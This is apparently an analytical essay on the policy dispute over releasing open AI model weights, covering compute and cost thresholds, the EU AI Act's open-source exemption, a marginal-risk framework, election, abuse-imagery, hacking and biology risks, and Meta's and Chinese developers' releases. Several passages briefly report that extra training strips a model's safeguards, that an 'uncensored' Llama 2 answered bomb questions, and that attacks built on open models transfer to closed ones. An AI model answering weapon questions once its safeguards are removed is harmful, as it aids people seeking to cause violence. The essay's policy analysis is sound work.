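Both versions would count as higher risk, the 7B model only because of its cost. That result doesn't depend much on the assumed price, since the 7B model costs more than $100,000 at any price above 54 cents an hour, and the 13B model does at any price above 27 cents.

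At $1 an hour, $100,000 would have bought Meta about 4.6 × 10²² operations, so the limit of 10²⁶ operations is about 2,200 times higher than the cost limit. Any model that reached it would have passed $100,000 long before, which makes the operations limit redundant because meeting either one is enough. The cost limit would probably cover most serious language models, including some from universities and small companies. It would also get stricter every year automatically, because the same money buys more computing.

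The limit on operations, which Harris took from the White House's executive order, would not cover any version of Llama 2. Even the largest, with 70 billion parameters, used less than 1% of that amount. Thiel told Hendrix that size and computing power are poor guides to harm, because even very small models can make explicit images with very little computing power. Stable Diffusion 1.5 would very likely meet Harris's separate criterion for models that produce highly realistic images, audio or video.

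### The European exemption

In his essay, Harris warned that companies and advocacy groups might be close to winning exemptions for open models from the EU's AI Act, citing three draft recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. He also mentioned this lobbying at the Senate hearing but didn't say what it had achieved.

The companies obtained a partial exemption. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does not apply to free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its bans, or are subject to its requirement that people be told they are dealing with AI. Under separate rules for general-purpose models such as Llama, developers who publish the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free licence don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They must still adopt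 a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

That limit is a tenth of the one Harris took from the White House, but the largest Llama 2 model, trained with about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, is still well below it. Llama 2 might not qualify for the exemption anyway, because Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

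The EU's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

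The amendment that postponed those rules also added a ban close to what Harris had asked for. He and Willner had written in IEEE Spectrum that companies might take notice if the law forbade them to provide AI systems that can produce child abuse images. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that the EU has banned AI systems that generate such material, or sexual images of people who haven't consented, from 2 December 2026. Open-source systems have no exemption from the Act's bans, but it is less clear how regulators will apply this one to a bare file of weights that an anonymous user has uploaded. Many copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 have stayed in circulation through such uploads.

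## The case for open models and the dispute over Harris's standing

Harris proposed these rules as a sociologist who had worked on social media, so an obvious objection is that he isn't an expert on the models he wants to restrict. Hardly anyone seems to have raised it in print. Defenders of open models have written a great deal since 2023, but no substantial reply appears to name Harris, even after IEEE Spectrum ran his article. Jeffries mocks people who, like Harris, compare AI to nuclear weapons in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, but his target is everyone who wants to outlaw open-source AI. The closest thing to a direct exchange is the Senate hearing where Mitchell of Hugging Face testified beside him.

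### What Harris is in a position to know

Harris's case against releasing weights depends partly on how easily people can remove a model's safeguards and how much a model would help someone build a weapon. His work on bias, deepfakes and elections gives him no special knowledge of either. He also seems to have left Meta before it released Llama 2, and neither his essay nor his testimony describes how Meta decided to release it.

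The answer to this objection is that his argument about weights rests on public evidence that anyone can check. His opponents accept most of it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues give the most careful defence of open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They agree that developers can't withdraw released weights or monitor their use, and that users can train the safeguards away, but they disagree with Harris about how much harm follows.

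In his essay, Harris also thanked two Berkeley computer scientists, Stuart Russell and Hany Farid, among many others, for support, feedback and conversations. He told the senators that Russell had invited him to conferences full of computer scientists working to stop AI from wiping out humanity, and that he found "almost no disagreement" with them about policy. But people who have spent their careers on that problem are likely to favour strict rules. The policies he listed were liability, licensing, registration and provenance data, so the agreement doesn't extend to restricting weights specifically.

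Harris's lack of technical training matters more for some of his forecasts than for others. He had studied election interference professionally, but he relied on other people's work for biological and chemical weapons. He cited testers who had found significant risks in early versions of GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are both closed models. It's reasonable to infer that an open model with the same abilities would be at least as dangerous, but he cited no test showing that an open model had them.

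His main claims fall into three groups according to how he knows them.

| Claim | Harris's basis for it |
|---|---|
| Facebook chose to show fewer viral videos in 2018 | Witnessed as an employee |
| Lobbyists got "shall" changed to "may" in California bills | Witnessed as an adviser |
| TikTok hired safety staff whom other companies had let go | Witnessed, by his account |
| Websites went on hosting Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Witnessed through his own enquiries, and open to public checking |
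| Preventing harm earns no credit in performance reviews | Heard from an acquaintance and others in the industry |
| An "uncensored" Llama 2 answered questions about bombs | Heard from a student |
| Safety teams shrank across the industry | Argued from the Free Press study and news reports |
| Nobody can recall released weights or keep their safeguards in place | Argued from published research |
| Open models make election interference and weapons easier | Argued from public sources, and partly a forecast |

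Everything in the table that Harris witnessed at Meta concerns social media, so his argument about open model weights has no extra credibility as inside testimony. But readers can accept that argument without trusting him.

### What openness is good for

When Meta released Llama 2, it published a statement of support from companies, investors and academics, who said that open development brings visibility, scrutiny and trust. The statement was short and didn't argue the point in detail, but Kapoor and colleagues do. The 25 authors include employees of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla as well as university researchers, so they aren't disinterested, but they give the limits of each benefit they describe.

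The first argument for open models is that they allow more outside scrutiny. Researchers, auditors and journalists can examine a model they have downloaded in ways they can't if it is only available through a web page, and they may notice harms to groups the developer never thought about. But they can't tell from the weights what data the developer used or what users are doing with the model.

Scientists also need models that stay the same. Companies regularly retire their closed models, and then nobody can repeat an experiment done on one. Safeguards can also hinder research. One group that wanted to simulate how people behave online, including abusive behavior, needed a model without filters. Kapoor and colleagues list research that open models have made possible, including a study showing that a little extra training removes safeguards and another showing that attacks developed on open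 models also work on closed ones. Harris relies on both findings, which outsiders would have had much more trouble establishing without open weights.

The economic argument is that a small company can adapt a model it couldn't afford to train. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of training the Llama 2 models at about $6 million, at early 2024 prices. A hospital or bank can also run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone. But open weights do little to reduce concentration among the few companies that sell chips and computing power. Developers of open models also don't see how people use them, so they have less information for improving the next version.

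Advocates also object to letting a few companies decide what everyone's AI may say. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of a "digital feudalism" in which people depend on services they can't inspect, adapt or control. Harris shares some of this worry, which is why he proposed publicly funded computing. He also wanted vetted researchers and civil society groups to have access to models before and after release. These measures would allow some outside scrutiny, but users still wouldn't have their own copies of the models.

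In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, mention the order as one of several signs that Washington wants to regulate AI. The order made a copy of open weights more valuable, because nobody can cut off a user who already has one. Harris treats this permanence purely as a danger, but it also guarantees a foreign business or university continued access to the model.

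Other writers doubt that open weights deliver as much as their supporters promise. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, argue that open weights are no panacea for democratisation, innovation or accountability. (Harris had cited Sharma, a law professor, to the senators for her idea of a malpractice regime for AI engineers.) Sarah Myers West, in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, warns against treating openness as a shortcut to competition or democratic control, though she also rejects leaving security to a few firms. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is more favourable in *Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, where it sees "significant value" in open models for security, competition and innovation.

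Mitchell said at the hearing that openness comes in degrees, which Harris also accepts. This suggests a compromise in which a host checks people's identities before they download a risky model. But Meta vetted applicants for the first Llama, and the weights still leaked. Such checks can deter casual misuse, but they don't stop determined people once an approved user shares the file.

### Measuring marginal risk

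Harris's nine reasons show why a criminal might prefer an open model. They don't show how much more harm the criminal could do with one, which Kapoor and colleagues call the marginal risk. They propose working it out in six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
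4. Look for evidence of what open models add, compared with closed models, web search or older software.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six left something out. They stress that this doesn't make those studies wrong. A study can skip a step and still concern a serious danger, so the scores measure the state of the evidence in early 2024 rather than the size of the risks.

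Harris does worse on **election disinformation**. He identifies the threat well enough, citing a US government assessment that Russia, China and Iran would probably use AI in their influence operations, but he says little about how much those operations achieve without it. His example of actual harm is Slovakia's close 2023 election, where a fake recording of the losing candidate discussing vote buying may have affected the result. He doesn't say what tool the forgers used, so we can't use the example to judge the risk of open weights.

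At the hearing Senator Blumenthal cited a group linked to the Iranian government that had used ChatGPT, a closed model, to write posts meant to divide Americans. Propagandists evidently don't need open weights. But the public learned of this group because OpenAI reported it, and no company could have done that if the group had been running a downloaded model. Bommasani told Kulp (2024) of Tech Brew, a technology news site, that people may know someone is interfering in an election without being able to tell whether the culprit used a language model. The shortage of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that open models are harmless here.

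In their comments on a study of AI propaganda, Kapoor and colleagues note that running fake accounts and avoiding moderators probably costs more than writing the posts, so cheaper writing may not change much. Harris comes close to agreeing in his essay, where he wrote that these threats work only at some scale and that platforms' checks on how accounts behave "could be more than sufficient" to deal with them. If he's right, platforms can handle much of the problem whether people or AI wrote the posts, and disinformation is a poor reason to restrict model weights.

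The 2024 elections partly tested Harris's fears. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who both co-wrote the marginal-risk paper, examined 78 cases of AI use in elections that year, which the magazine Wired had collected. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and thought people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Both already doubted the danger, and a list of cases that journalists noticed will miss some covert operations, especially text-only ones. Still, the "catastrophic effects" on elections that Harris had thought possible did not show up in those cases.

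Harris's best case is child abuse imagery. Kapoor and colleagues credited only one study with covering all six steps, an earlier report on such images by Thiel and two colleagues. As a baseline, the report found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums it covered, and it traced most of them to Stable Diffusion. It also described the added harm: people can make new images of a child who has already been abused, investigators have to separate generated pictures from those of children who need rescuing, and offenders can claim that real pictures are fake.

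Kapoor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about sexual images of people who haven't consented. People made such images before open models existed, first with Photoshop and later with a Telegram bot that produced more than 100,000 of them. But someone can train a version of an open model to depict a particular person, and others can then use it without any skill. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable and pointed to real victims.

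They were less hopeful about Harris's remedy. They thought it generally infeasible to stop image models of this kind from spreading, because the models can run on an iPhone or a laptop. They considered it feasible and warranted to crack down on versions built specially for abuse, and on the images themselves. This supports Harris's pressure on sites such as Civitai much better than his proposed pause on new releases. A pause could prevent the release of a better image generator, but it would do nothing about the models that abusers already have.

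### Who has to prove what

Kapoor and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover risks nobody has thought of yet and has no way of weighing benefits against risks. The first gap matters because Harris's argument from irreversibility is largely about unforeseen risks. He imagines a developer discovering, after release, that a version of its model can design biological weapons, a possibility that a study of known kinds of misuse can't rule out.

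The two sides differ most over the burden of proof. Harris thinks that before releasing a model, developers should show that nobody can repurpose it for harm. Kapoor and colleagues want those who say openness is dangerous to provide evidence of marginal risk. Either demand is very hard to meet in full, so whoever bears the burden will usually lose.

In July 2024, the US agency NTIA recommended that the government not restrict the release of weights for the time being, because the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled out a future need for them. It wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. This position rejects Harris's proposed pause, but not his view that some models may need restrictions. Its weakness is that evidence of a dangerous ability might emerge only after someone has released a model that has it.

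### Hacking and biology

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. They knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded with an open model. They also showed that ChatGPT and Llama 2 could both spot the same error in a piece of code, so attackers could get much the same help from ChatGPT, a closed model. They assumed that defenders would still have better tools than attackers in the future.

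That judgement was about much weaker models than today's, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the answer to change as models improved. A developer could remove material on cyberattacks from the training data before releasing a more capable model. This might not make the model safe, though, because much of its hacking ability would probably come from general skill with software.

In biology, the best experiment so far supports Harris's critics. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. This is stronger evidence than the fluent answers Harris's student got from Llama 2, because participants had to carry out the tasks themselves and the trial had a comparison group.

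However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. It also tested novices, whereas Harris worried most about organised groups with some technical staff. People who already have laboratory skills might benefit more from a model's advice, or they might need it less.

### Meta's change of course

Meta is no longer as committed to publishing model weights as it was when Harris criticised it in 2023. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without releasing the weights. *Life After Llama* calls this a pivot away from the company's open-weights strategy. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include new open models.

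In August, Meta released the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and said it would release those of a version of the more advanced Spark "in the coming weeks", according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes a coordinated media campaign around the release, in which Zuckerberg argued that American open models should be the best in the world and that obstacles to them should be removed.

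In October Meta introduced Muse Wonder as its most capable model, so even the promised version of Spark would no longer be its best. The August announcements show that Meta has resumed publishing some weights, but not that it publishes those of its leading models. Fortune reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also generally keep their most advanced models closed.

### Chinese models and American rules

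Chinese companies now make the strongest open-weight models, which weakens the case for rules that bind only American developers. Brooks credits models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 with reviving American interest in open source. Krikorian (2026) argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that China is using open models to spread its technology around the world while Washington treats AI as something to lock away. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which has long campaigned for open software.

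*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a 2026 commentary, quotes David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, as saying that there is no reason to stop American models from doing what Chinese models do freely. This is a serious objection when applied to open weights. If an American company withholds a model and a Chinese one of similar ability is free to download, criminals can use the Chinese one instead. The argument is weaker when the American model is well ahead, because withholding it then denies criminals abilities they can't get elsewhere, at least until other models catch up.

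Harris's proposed registration rule and liability for hosts would cover Chinese models on American websites as well as American ones. Law-abiding companies would probably comply. Baksh (2025), in *Open-source AI backers share security concerns, urge provenance review*, quotes David Cox of IBM as saying that people were already worried the government might forbid them to use attractive Chinese software. But a criminal could download the same file from a server abroad, so the rules would restrict honest users more than dishonest ones.

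The advocates in Baksh's report asked policymakers not to treat open models differently from closed ones, meaning that open models should face no extra restrictions. Harris's slogan, "no exemptions", sounds similar, but he means that open models should get no relief from restrictions.

Harris recognized that other countries could undercut the rules he proposed, and in 2023 he hoped for a treaty or a new international agency. He thought China was "already far ahead of the US" in regulating AI. Toner likewise told senators in 2024 that China regulated the industry quite heavily, and that companies used competition with China as an all-purpose excuse to avoid rules at home. But Chinese companies have kept publishing open models, and a pause on American releases would not have stopped them.
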